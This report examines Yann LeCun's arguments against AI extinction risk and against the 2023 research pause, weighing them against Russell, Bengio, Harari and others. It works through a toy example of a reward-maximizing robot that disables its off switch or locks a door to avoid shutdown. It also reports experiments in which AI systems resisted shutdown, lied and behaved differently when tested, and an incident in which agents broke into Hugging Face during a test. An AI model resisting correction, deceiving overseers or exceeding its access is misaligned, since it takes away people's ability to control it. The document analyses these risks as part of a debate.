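# Yann LeCun on French public radio: his case against AI doom and a research pause

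## LeCun's interviews on France Inter and France Culture, 2019–2025

Yann LeCun, born near Paris in 1960, is a French-American computer scientist and a prominent opponent of the idea that artificial intelligence threatens human survival. He made his name in deep learning, in which a network of simple connected units learns from examples rather than following hand-written rules. A procedure compares the network's output for each example with the right answer and slightly adjusts the strength of the connections, repeating this until errors become rare. From 1988 LeCun led work at Bell Labs in New Jersey on networks that read printed and handwritten characters, and several companies adopted a cheque-reading system he had helped develop. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Facebook, now Meta, hired him in 2013 to run its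 AI research laboratory. He left in 2025 to co-found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of that company and a professor at New York University.

In the dispute that made LeCun known outside his field, existential risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Hinton and Bengio signed a public warning about it in 2023, but LeCun did not. His opinion has particular standing in France. He and Joseph Sifakis are the only French winners of the Turing Award, as JFB (2024) points out in *Un livre de Yann Le Cun*.

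France Inter and France Culture, two French public radio stations, are natural places for LeCun to explain his views to the country. He may have given interviews on them between 2019 and 2025, but this report has no confirmed date, presenter or transcript for any, so it is hard to establish what he said there. The account of his views below draws on a press file, a book, print interviews and one conversation on a sister station, franceinfo.

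### Two stations, two kinds of interview

Both stations belong to Radio France, France's state-owned national radio company. A speaker at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, said the company had 4,621 staff in January 2024, including 915 journalists. France Inter is the general station and broadcasts news, talk, comedy and music to a very large audience. France Culture has fewer listeners and broadcasts documentaries and programmes about ideas, the arts and science.

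An interview on France Inter's morning show is short, and its subject usually comes from the day's news. According to Radio France, Nicolas Demorand presented the show from seven to ten, Monday to Thursday, in the 2023–24 season. Sonia Devillers joined him at 7.50 and Léa Salamé from 8.20, and a debate followed at 9.05. The 7.50 guest has about ten minutes before the eight o'clock news, so a scientist asked whether AI is dangerous has time to give a conclusion, an image and perhaps one reason. The 8.20 slot, the *grand entretien*, is longer but sometimes has two guests.

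France Culture gives its guests more time. Ircam, the Paris institute for music research, reproduces the page of a 50-minute France Culture programme on AI with the philosopher Daniel Andler. Its producers started from what they called a moral panic, set off when the public began using GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. Sorbonne Université's *Professors interviewed in a France Culture podcast* (2025) lists another programme under 4 February 2025, in which a computer scientist, an ethicist and an engineer discussed AI that might surpass humans. The first question was whether people even share a definition of such AI. A guest who thinks the fear rests on confusion about what intelligence is would have far more time to explain why in this format than at ten to eight on the morning show. The same person could therefore flatly dismiss the fear on the morning show and argue carefully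 against it on France Culture in the same week without having changed their mind.

LeCun was not among the three guests on that February 2025 programme, nor among those whom Radio France's *IA : il faut qu’on s’parle !* (2025) announced for France Inter's day on AI six days later. These two absences don't show whether he was interviewed at other times in the period. The record is blank for the weeks around his book's launch in October 2019, for the spring and summer of 2023, and for 2024, all times when an invitation would have been likely.

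Guest lists could one day fill the gaps in the record of LeCun's interviews. Radio France (2026) publishes monthly tables that give each speaker's station, programme and subject, and sort speakers into types such as "intellectuals, experts and analysts" or "representatives of organisations". The January 2026 table does not cover earlier years. LeCun could have been placed in either category, because until 2025 he was both a university professor and a senior employee of Meta. Listeners would weigh his reassurance differently depending on which job the presenter mentioned.

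### Before ChatGPT

In February 2016 LeCun became a visiting professor at the Collège de France, a Paris institution whose lectures are free and open to the public. He held a one-year chair in computing that the college had created with Inria, the national institute for computer science, and gave his inaugural lecture on 4 February. In its press file, *Le « Deep learning », une révolution en Intelligence artificielle* (2016), the college wrote of fears about AI that "il les comprend mais les modère" (he understands them but moderates them). This is a press office's paraphrase, and press offices like their professors to sound measured, but it still shows him as conciliatory towards people with these fears.

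Interviewers in those years mostly wanted to know what the technology was. *Apprendre aux machines à penser* (LeCun, 2017), an interview published in a French review, has a subtitle about whether teaching machines to think is a major challenge for the economy and a step forward for humanity. The interviewer began by asking for a simple definition and for the difference between AI, machine learning and deep learning. LeCun started with the capacity of machines to make decisions.

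The nearest thing to a confirmed broadcast is from 20 October 2018, the year before this section's period begins, when LeCun spoke to Jérôme Colombain on franceinfo, Radio France's rolling news station. Gènéthique, a French bioethics news site, published a summary in English. They discussed the gap between machines and brains, and LeCun's main example was the self-driving car. He said a person learns to drive in about twenty hours, while a car trained with the methods of the day would need hundreds or thousands of hours on the road and would cause thousands of accidents. Simulation helps, but it is never perfect.

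He attributed the difference to what he called a model of the world, the knowledge built up from infancy that lets a person foresee the result of an action. A driver, for example, doesn't have to hit a tree to learn that it is a bad idea. In their first months, babies learn an enormous amount about how things behave, and people underrate this as intelligence because it feels automatic. "We don't know how to train machines" to do the same, he said.

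In the English version of the summary, LeCun says that present technology can reproduce the brain functions of animals as simple as rats. This contradicts the surrounding text, so the translation probably left out a "not".

Nothing in Gènéthique's account concerns danger, so it doesn't show whether Colombain asked LeCun about extinction on public radio, or how LeCun answered if he did. It does show that LeCun already held the technical opinion behind his later reassurance four years before ChatGPT, when there was no pause letter for him to argue against.

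A year later, on 16 October 2019, the Paris popular-science publisher Odile Jacob released his book for general readers, *Quand la machine apprend* (*When Machines Learn*), under the French spelling of his name, Le Cun. According to the publisher, Le Cun (2019) argues that computing has fundamentally changed because machines can now learn from experience instead of only following written instructions, and can acquire some abilities once thought uniquely human. The applications range from face recognition and translation to finding tumours in medical images. The book is partly a memoir of invention and partly an account of artificial neural networks and the brain research that inspired them.

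The publisher says the book sheds light on the future of AI, "its impacts, its promises, and its risks", but does not mention extinction or machines escaping control. In its 2016 press file, by contrast, the college addressed people's fears directly and recorded LeCun's attitude to them. A publisher's description is weak evidence of how a book handles a subject, and this one was written to sell. The publisher invites readers to witness "the birth of this new form of intelligence" and describes machines that learn by themselves. This is much grander than what LeCun had told franceinfo a year earlier, when he emphasized how much a baby learns that no machine could.

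### The pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained to predict text. Given some text, the model computes the probability of each possible next fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. With training on a vast amount of writing, this simple procedure turned out to be good enough to answer questions, write computer code and hold a conversation. GPT-4, a stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023.

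The pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is dated eight days later. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published it online. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every important developer, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules that outsiders could audit. The pause would apply only to the race to build ever larger models, not to other AI research. The signatories cited present-day harms, such as propaganda and job losses, as well as the risk of "loss of control of our civilization".

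Bengio signed the open letter calling for a pause, as did the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk appeared on 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, drafted it so that people who disagreed about remedies could still sign. Signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio headed the list, which also included the chief executives of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

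None of those three executives had signed the letter, which would have meant asking their own companies to stop. They could accept the Statement because it commits its signatories only to an opinion about how serious the danger is, so their companies could go on training models.

Of the three men who shared the Turing Award, Bengio signed both the letter and the Statement, Hinton signed only the Statement, and LeCun signed neither. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he disagreed with the letter's premise.

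### The questions change

From then on, interviewers asked LeCun whether humanity would survive, where earlier they had asked what deep learning was and when cars would drive themselves. The French weekly Le Point arranged a video debate between LeCun in New York and Harari in Jerusalem on the promises, dangers and future of AI, and told its readers that it had failed to get the two to agree. The magazine still opened with the older kind of question, asking each man to define intelligence. LeCun defined it as the ability to perceive a situation, plan a response and act to reach a goal. He told franceinfo that planning depends on foreseeing consequences, so by his own definition the machines of 2018 fell well short.

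In *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, a June 2023 article for business readers, Taylor (2023) contrasted LeCun's view with a survey of chief executives, many of whom thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. LeCun called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" and said AI would not take over the world or destroy humanity.

The tone is very different from the earlier description of LeCun as someone who understood the fears and moderated them. It is less clear how much his views had changed. A press office wrote the earlier phrase, while the later one is his own. The fear he was answering had also grown, from a general unease about thinking machines to a forecast of extinction by a specific date. Someone who thought the unease exaggerated in 2016 could find the forecast absurd in 2023 without having changed their mind.

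The arrival of ChatGPT changed LeCun's estimate of what LLMs could do, but not his view of their limits. In an interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said he was among the researchers who had not expected LLMs to work so well. He attributed part of the excitement to the public finally having something to play with, and said he had been trying to dampen it a little. He held that making the same systems bigger and training them on more data would not produce human intelligence. He had made a similar argument to Colombain about cars, that more of the same training does not supply what is missing.

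While LeCun worked at Meta, a listener could suspect that his calm suited his employer. But he kept the same view after he left. The French technology site Developpez.com then reported, in *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, that he had no fear at all of human extinction and thought Amodei was deluding himself on the subject. Some suspicion remains, because LeCun now chairs a company built on the bet that LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that belief is also one of his reasons for thinking the alarm misplaced.

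## Why LeCun says AI will not escape human control

LeCun says that LLMs will not lead to human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. He also says that an intelligent machine would not want to dominate anyone, that engineers will choose its goals and limits, and that they will have time to correct their mistakes. Only the claim about LLMs has a known precedent on public radio, in the 2018 franceinfo conversation about cars. The other three claims come from magazine interviews, the summary of a lecture and a long argument on Facebook.

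LeCun's claim about LLMs and his claim about control could each be true without the other. LLMs could be a dead end and their replacement could still escape control, or LLMs could reach human level and stay under control. In the conversation he and Manyika published in 2026, LeCun said he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. So even if he is right about LLMs, that only gives people more time to solve the problem of control.

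### Why he thinks LLMs fall short

In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun gave a more exact definition of the world model he had described on franceinfo. It is a system that predicts the next state of the world from an estimate of the current state and an action the machine might take. A machine with such a model can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model and picking one that achieves its assigned goal. People plan this way in unfamiliar situations.

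An LLM, by contrast, produces its answer one fragment at a time, without searching among possible answers for the best one. Developers can train it on more and more questions, but there are always many uncommon ones it hasn't been trained on. LeCun told Manyika that on those questions, a system that seemed amazingly smart can suddenly look stupid.

LeCun thinks that training the same kind of system on video doesn't solve the problem. A model can give each possible next word a probability because the number of words is finite, but nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a film. He proposes predicting only an abstract description of the scene and leaving out the details that no one could predict. Physicists similarly calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume, ignoring the positions of the molecules.

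LeCun also argues that LLMs learn from far less data than a young child does. He told TIME in January 2024 that a typical LLM trains on about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of roughly two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which a person would need 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in more than 10¹⁵ bytes, at least fifty times as much as the LLM.

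His interviewer objected that the text contains the whole history of human knowledge, while the child mostly sees basic facts about space and objects. LeCun answered that most human knowledge is the kind the child learns and is never written down. He may be right, but counting bytes doesn't prove it. By his own account of video, most of what reaches the eye is detail that a good learner should discard, so the useful part of the child's 10¹⁵ bytes could be quite small.

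The most serious evidence against LeCun's view of LLMs came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's model. Mathematicians had been trying for about 150 years to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day. People can hardly read the proof, as Landymore (2026) explained in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, but that doesn't affect whether it is correct.

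In the 2024 interview, LeCun said that LLMs "can't really reason" and that the systems of the day couldn't invent new things, though he allowed that future systems would be "a different story". But his claim about reasoning described a limit of the whole approach, and the proof is very hard to reconcile with that claim.

Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence, AI that would exceed people across the board, was on its way. LeCun called an AI that still can't drive "une drôle de superintelligence" (a funny sort of superintelligence), according to Imperatrice (2026), in *La superintelligence est en train d’arriver*. He had used the same example on franceinfo eight years earlier. Driverless taxis do carry passengers in some American cities, so the remark works better as a point about how much practice machines need. It is also a better objection to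 Wang's word "superintelligence" than to the proof, since a machine that is slow to learn driving can still do mathematics that nobody had managed before.

His earlier remarks to Manyika contain a better answer. He said some systems are no longer pure LLMs, because they generate many candidate answers and a second network picks the best. He called this a very primitive form of search. It works particularly well for computer programs and mathematical proofs, because a machine can check them. Mathematics is therefore one of the areas where his objections to LLMs matter least, and success there need not carry over to physical work in a kitchen or on a building site.

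Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and another long-standing critic of LLMs, pointed out in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and concluded that human-level AI had not arrived. Alpöge agrees that he guided the work. In his account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he steered Claude to the right setting, but Claude far outpaced him near the end.

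Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can be definitively tested, including improving AI. This is a problem for LeCun's defence because, if machines can check progress in AI research as they check proofs, LLMs could help researchers find what LLMs lack, and LeCun would have less time than he is counting on.

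In July 2026, LeCun was still calling LLMs a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). That February, at a summit in New Delhi, he had said that human-level AI might arrive within the lifetimes of younger people, Deepali reported in *LeCun at AI India Impact Summit* (2026). When someone there asked him about superintelligence, LeCun, then 65, replied "Possibly not in mine", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026).

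### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting a human trait onto machines. In "Don't fear the Terminator", a short 2019 piece in Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. He told TIME that humans are a social species with a hierarchy, so evolution gave some of them a desire for influence. Orangutans are clever but lack this desire, he said, because they are mostly solitary and it would be useless to them. He also argues that the cleverest people usually aren't the ones who want to be in charge. In his view, machines would have this drive only if someone built it in, which would be stupid, and nobody would buy the result.

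The interviewer made two good objections. People with the urge to dominate do end up in power, even if they are few, and humans rule the planet while orangutans don't. LeCun answered that machines would be subservient because people would set their goals.

But an AI might try to take over without any wish to dominate, according to an argument called instrumental convergence. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources, because both help it reach the goal. Stuart Russell made this argument to LeCun in a Facebook discussion of the Scientific American piece. A reader preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a toy world where a robot is rewarded only for bringing coffee, a person might switch it off, and a button disables that person. The robot has no hatred, love of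 power or survival instinct, but its best strategy is to press the button because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

In a milder version, the robot disables its own off switch and leaves the person alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delivering the coffee gives the robot a reward of 1 and there is a 0.1 chance that someone switches it off before it delivers. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If it first disables the switch, it always delivers, and its expected reward is 1. A robot that picks the action with the highest expected reward will therefore disable the switch.

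Zador replied that killing people is a strange way to get coffee. People might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, so the plan would be risky unless the robot was all-powerful, and then it would have endless other ways to stay on, such as putting a force field around the switch. Russell answered that he had proved something about a world he had defined, and that changing the definition didn't refute the proof. He added that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent.

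LeCun replied that subgoals of this kind are much weaker than built-in drives, since otherwise orangutans would seek power too. The robot example partly supports him, because disabling the switch is worth only 0.1 and any stronger consideration would outweigh that. But a weak reason is enough if the robot has no reason to leave the switch alone, and it gets stronger as the task becomes more valuable. If the task were worth 1,000, with the same chance of shutdown, disabling the switch would be worth 100.

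Russell's example shows that a harmless goal can lead to harmful behaviour, but not how often it would. A later *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* found confusion on all sides and argued that the participants should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy. Zador came closest to addressing this when he guessed that killing everyone would be advantageous only in vanishingly rare cases. He gave no calculation, though, and an AI could much more easily end up disabling a switch than killing everyone.

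### Goals and guardrails

LeCun accepts that a badly designed coffee robot would be dangerous, but he doesn't believe anyone would build one. Cars without brakes would kill people, he wrote to Russell, but he asked why engineers would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes. The robot's equivalent of brakes is another term in its objective, a penalty for interfering with the switch. With the numbers above, any penalty greater than 0.1 is enough, because disabling the switch then earns the robot less than 0.9.

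The designer has to foresee every harmful route, which is difficult. For example, the engineers might set the penalty at 0.5, five times what they need, but the robot could also lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch.

| What the robot does | Expected reward without a penalty | Expected reward with a 0.5 penalty on disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 0.9 | 0.9 |
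| Disables the switch | 1 | 0.5 |
| Locks the kitchen door | 1 | 1 |

The penalty works as the engineers intended, but the robot still locks the door. The engineers can penalize that too, but a more capable robot has more options, including some its designers haven't thought of. Richard Mallah made this objection in the 2019 debate, saying that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective.

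LeCun also argued that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. If a machine behaves unexpectedly, its makers can add new terms to its objective, just as societies pass laws. He said this should be easier with machines because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. A machine can also still be physically attacked. If all else fails, he argued, a second machine with similar computing power, built only to neutralize the first, would win because specialists beat generalists.

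The answer about delivered coffee works only for tasks that end. Elliot Olds, who had started the exchange, gave the example of a system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, which is a task that never ends. Adding new terms later is a much stronger idea, but it works only if the machine doesn't block them. For the coffee robot, a correction that stops it fetching coffee is as bad for its goal as being switched off, so the calculation that favours disabling the switch also favours blocking the correction. Russell called the idea of a guardian machine frankly terrifying. Bengio worried that guardians would carry weapons and might have faulty objectives themselves. LeCun said they would be more like police, with authority only over other machines.

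LeCun later built guardrails into a design called objective-driven AI. In the summary of a lecture at the Collège de France, from his years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he proposed a system centred on a world model, which predicts the consequences of a sequence of actions. The system scores those consequences against a set of objectives and looks for the sequence with the best score. Some objectives describe the task, and others are guardrails, which according to the summary "garantissent" (guarantee) that the system stays safe and controllable.

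LeCun's design has an advantage over an LLM because its guardrails apply to every decision, including those in situations nobody foresaw. Developers mostly shape an LLM's behaviour in advance, by having people rate its answers and adjusting it to make good answers more likely. It may still answer badly when a question is unlike any it was trained on.

"Guarantee" is too strong a word, however. A guardrail can only apply to what the world model predicts, and LeCun wants that model to leave out a great deal. If a coffee robot's model left out a cat's movements as unpredictable detail, the robot could not apply a rule against stepping on cats. Someone also has to write the rule, which is the locked-door problem again.

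The design also weakens one of LeCun's reassurances. He told Russell in 2019 that almost no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained a system to optimize an objective, he said, but it then carried out its task without regard to that objective, so it could not depart from its original behaviour. An objective-driven system optimizes its objectives while it acts. This gives engineers a better place to put guardrails, but it also makes the system much more like Russell's robot than an LLM is. If LeCun is right that LLMs are a dead end, and his design replaces them, instrumental convergence becomes more relevant.

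By 2026 there was evidence about how well developers control existing AI systems. Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) summarizes a talk in which Bengio said that advanced systems in controlled experiments had tried to resist shutdown, lied to reach their goals and behaved differently when they detected that researchers were testing them. Some had crossed ethical boundaries to avoid replacement. Outside such experiments, METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

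Capable companies have built and run systems whose safeguards failed, while LeCun's safer design was still a research project. This counts against his claim that nobody would be foolish enough to build powerful machines without adequate safeguards. He could fairly defend his design by saying that these systems were LLMs without the guardrails he has in mind, but that doesn't support his claim about what people would build.

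### Whether there will be time to correct mistakes

LeCun expects AI to become safer over time, as earlier machines did. He told Russell that early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts. Making AI safe would be a long and arduous process, he told TIME, but he called it preposterous that somebody could turn on a gigantic computer and have it take over the world the next minute. He said there are millions of ways to build a dangerous AI, but the 
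important question is whether there is a way to build a good one.

Finding one safe way to build AI is enough only if everybody uses it. Mallah pointed out in the 2019 debate that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. Bengio worried that a single person, through stupidity or greed for power, might release a dangerous system even when others knew how to build a safe one. LeCun replied to the general concern by saying that threats to humanity's existence "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell gave climate change as a counterexample. Nobody created oil companies to endanger humanity, he argued, but they pursued profit, became very powerful and campaigned successfully against attempts to stop them. Climate change is an enormous harm that nobody designed, though many people would dispute that it threatens human existence.

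Harari pressed LeCun about time in their debate for Le Point. *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence* (Grallet and Pons, 2023) is an English version of the debate, posted online on 18 May 2023. It refers readers to a French article, "Intelligence artificielle : le débat choc et inédit Harari-Le Cun", which is probably Le Point's original. The English version has LeCun saying that research "pauses" no danger where he must have said "poses", so its quotations of him may not be exact.

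LeCun compared AI to a knife, which people can use to cook or to kill. Harari replied that a knife can't decide anything, and that AI is the first tool that could replace people in making decisions. He said industrial societies learned to manage their technology only after terrible failures, including Nazism, communism and two world wars, and that humanity survived because the technology of the time wasn't powerful enough to destroy it. He feared that with AI there might be no second attempt. LeCun said that people could have said the same of every technological revolution, and that the printing press had brought religious wars but also the Enlightenment. Harari answered that printing could never have destroyed everyone.

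Harari and LeCun both used Facebook as evidence. Harari said its algorithms were meant to increase traffic and ended up spreading hate because hate increased it, although no manager had asked for that. LeCun said this would have been accurate around 2015, but that the company had since measured the bad effects and completely changed the system. He had told Russell much the same in 2019, and Russell took it as proof of his own point, because a competent company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. The company did correct it, as LeCun says, but Harari noted that nobody could undo the elections held in the meantime. He thought Donald Trump owed his 2016 victory partly to those algorithms.

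Gradual correction works only if harm stays small enough to survive and slow enough to notice. Bengio made this his main concern at the end of the 2019 exchange. He wrote that the damage was limited and local when only weak agents made mistakes. As companies, governments and perhaps AI systems grow more powerful, they can exploit gaps in the rules more easily, and each gap allows more damage, with less warning and less time to react. His case for catastrophic risk therefore requires only that power grow faster than people's ability to correct it, which could happen through steady progress, without a machine that takes over the minute someone turns it on.

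LeCun may be right that progress towards human-level AI will be gradual overall, but particular abilities can arrive well before anyone has prepared for them. The Riemann proof is some evidence of this. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and around 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the true surprise was smaller. The proof still came years earlier than expected, in a field where experts had been watching AI closely.

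Bengio suspected in 2019 that part of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. He wrote that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell was not. In a world of eight billion people, a 0.1% chance of failure would mean an expected loss of eight million lives. LeCun didn't adopt the 99.9% figure. He thought they were "arguing about the sex of angels" until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous intelligent machine.

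## Why he opposed the pause and defends open research

LeCun gave his fullest answer to the pause letter in April 2023, in a streamed conversation with Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. No confirmed French radio interview covers the letter. Ng also opposed the pause, and he, not LeCun, argued that nobody could enforce it.

LeCun's first reaction was that calling for a delay in research smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism", meaning a deliberate effort to keep people from knowledge. This is the earliest confirmed use of the charge, and it was in English. It is unclear whether he repeated it in French that spring, in print or on air. The phrase "obscurantisme médiéval" in Le Monde Informatique's *Yann LeCun accuse le patron d’Anthropic de vouloir freiner les modèles d’IA* (2026) translates an English post he wrote more than three years later.

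### Four objections to a pause

LeCun thought a pause would hold back the research that makes AI safer. He said that language models built to classify text, unlike ChatGPT, had let technology companies detect hate speech in most of the world's languages, which was impossible a few years earlier. Ng added that ChatGPT was already much less toxic than the models it was developed from, and that more work on safety would be better than a blanket halt.

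But the pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, as Bengio's institute, Mila, noted in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. At a press conference after the letter came out, Bengio said he wanted people to understand very large systems better, make them more robust and learn how to audit them. Researchers could have done most of that with GPT-4 and earlier models. Some problems may show up only in stronger systems, so the pause would have held back some of this work, but much less than LeCun implied.

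LeCun also weakened this objection himself. Later in the conversation, he complained that OpenAI had gone from a fairly open laboratory to a company that revealed nothing about how its products worked. He said GPT-4 was product development, not research. If so, the charge of obscurantism doesn't fit the proposal very well, because a halt to training GPT-4's successors would mostly have delayed products, and the science he wanted to protect could have continued.

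He also considered the discussion premature, as he had in 2019. He said nobody can design seat belts for a car that doesn't exist. Ng asked what good it would do to pause for six months at the start if reaching human-level AI would take fifty years.

Bengio said he worried that people could misuse powerful tools and that society wasn't ready. Those concerns didn't depend on human-level AI being close. He agreed that six months wouldn't be enough, "but we have to start somewhere". When someone in the audience asked about their disagreement, LeCun attributed it partly to politics, and said Bengio thought it intrinsically bad for companies to control a technology for profit. That may have been part of it, but Bengio gave different reasons at the press conference.

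The seat-belt comparison has held up poorly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, LeCun said the break-in was totally preventable. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done what they were asked, but that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He thought many AI laboratories lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, there was useful safety work to do on systems that already existed, and a good case for the outside audits that the signatories had proposed three years earlier.

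LeCun's third objection was that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. He didn't object to rules for AI products that endanger the public, since governments already have such rules for drugs, cars and aircraft. Asked what would justify a pause, he said that if a small trial of a product revealed real rather than imagined harm, its makers should stop deploying it, but that this still wouldn't be a reason to ban research.

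But harm can come before there is a product. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a test. The programmer who writes as antirez expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, perhaps while its staff are testing a new model. He makes this point to defend open models, but it also counts against rules that apply only once a product is on sale.

Ng allowed one exception to the freedom of research. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to contain certain experiments on DNA. Ng thought they were right, because a new virus could escape and even the most powerful government couldn't stop it. He saw no realistic risk of AI escaping, and said governments could always make companies shut down their servers. His case against restricting AI research therefore depends on whether people can control AI.

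Ng said that laboratories and countries were competing too hard to slow down, and that a law forcing them to would be terrible innovation policy. The laboratories did carry on, but the request was voluntary, and no government imposed the moratorium that the signatories had wanted as a fallback. Ng's remark about servers suggests that a government could stop a training run on its territory. It couldn't do so abroad, and Bengio wanted international talks like those on nuclear weapons.

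LeCun and Ng weren't alone in opposing the letter. *Moratoire artificiel* (2023), an essay in the French review *Esprit*, argued that a moratorium could help the institutions it was supposed to restrain, since they already had large language models. It also noted that Elon Musk, one of the first to sign, had dismantled the ethics committees in his own companies. By the autumn, LeCun's case centred on a similar suspicion.

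### Why he wants models to be open

In October 2023 LeCun accused the heads of leading AI companies of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) lists his targets as Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* lists Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in place of Amodei. LeCun argued that the real catastrophe would be a small number of companies controlling AI.

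LeCun told the VivaTech trade fair in Paris in June 2026 that virtually all the information people consume would soon reach them through AI assistants, Maddyness reported. He argues that people need a choice of assistants because every model, like every newspaper, has a bias. Few organisations have the enormous computing power needed to train the largest models, so he wants open base models that others can adapt to their own languages and cultures, with contributions from many people, as on Wikipedia. If rules make it too risky or expensive to release such models, he warns, a handful of American and Chinese companies will decide what everyone else reads. He considers that a greater danger than anything people might do with an open model.

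LeCun's case for open research gained support that same month, when the US government cut off foreign users from Fable and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's models. According to *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA* (Alcolea, 2026), the ban on Fable 5 applied even to Anthropic's own non-American staff. People abroad who relied on these models had no say in losing them. No government can switch off a model that people have already downloaded. LeCun responded, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" (*LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, TechCentral.ie, 2026).

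Safety rules may not be the main threat to openness, since companies can also close their models for commercial reasons. When an audience member asked LeCun in April 2023 whether he worried that a few companies would own the most advanced models, he said no, because he expected competition to spread them quickly. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* noted in its account of his VivaTech talk that by 2026 Meta had largely stopped releasing its best work and the leading open models were Chinese.

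Open weights let users inspect and change a model's parameters, but the makers don't necessarily publish their source code or training data, BetaKit explained. An assistant built on such a model may inherit biases that its new owners can't trace. LeCun is promoting a partial remedy, Project Tapestry, which uses federated learning to let many groups train a shared model without pooling their data.

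### The problem of recall

Nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it. This protects users from a government that wants to cut them off, but it also leaves a developer who discovers a danger after release able to do very little. In a post Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei wrote that it is very difficult to put guardrails on open models or monitor their use, and that developers can't withdraw released weights.

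This is a serious problem for LeCun, because his approach to safety relies on trying things out and correcting mistakes. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot from its own servers, but not thousands of copies from other people's computers. In this respect, open weights are more like Ng's escaped virus than his servers.

Amodei's main example is biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years at best. When security disasters came up at VivaTech, LeCun replied that email had brought spam and scams, and that people had fixed those too. But spam did its damage in small amounts, while engineers improved their filters, and there wouldn't be time to develop a defence that way during a pandemic.

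LeCun gave a more direct answer in Seoul in October 2026, while rejecting new calls to slow AI down. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported his claim that developers can fine-tune LLMs (train them a little further) so that they don't give dangerous answers. This works reasonably well while the developer keeps the model, but someone who has the weights can fine-tune it again to remove the restriction. Better protection may be possible, since Amodei himself mentions promising research on training methods that could make open models safer.

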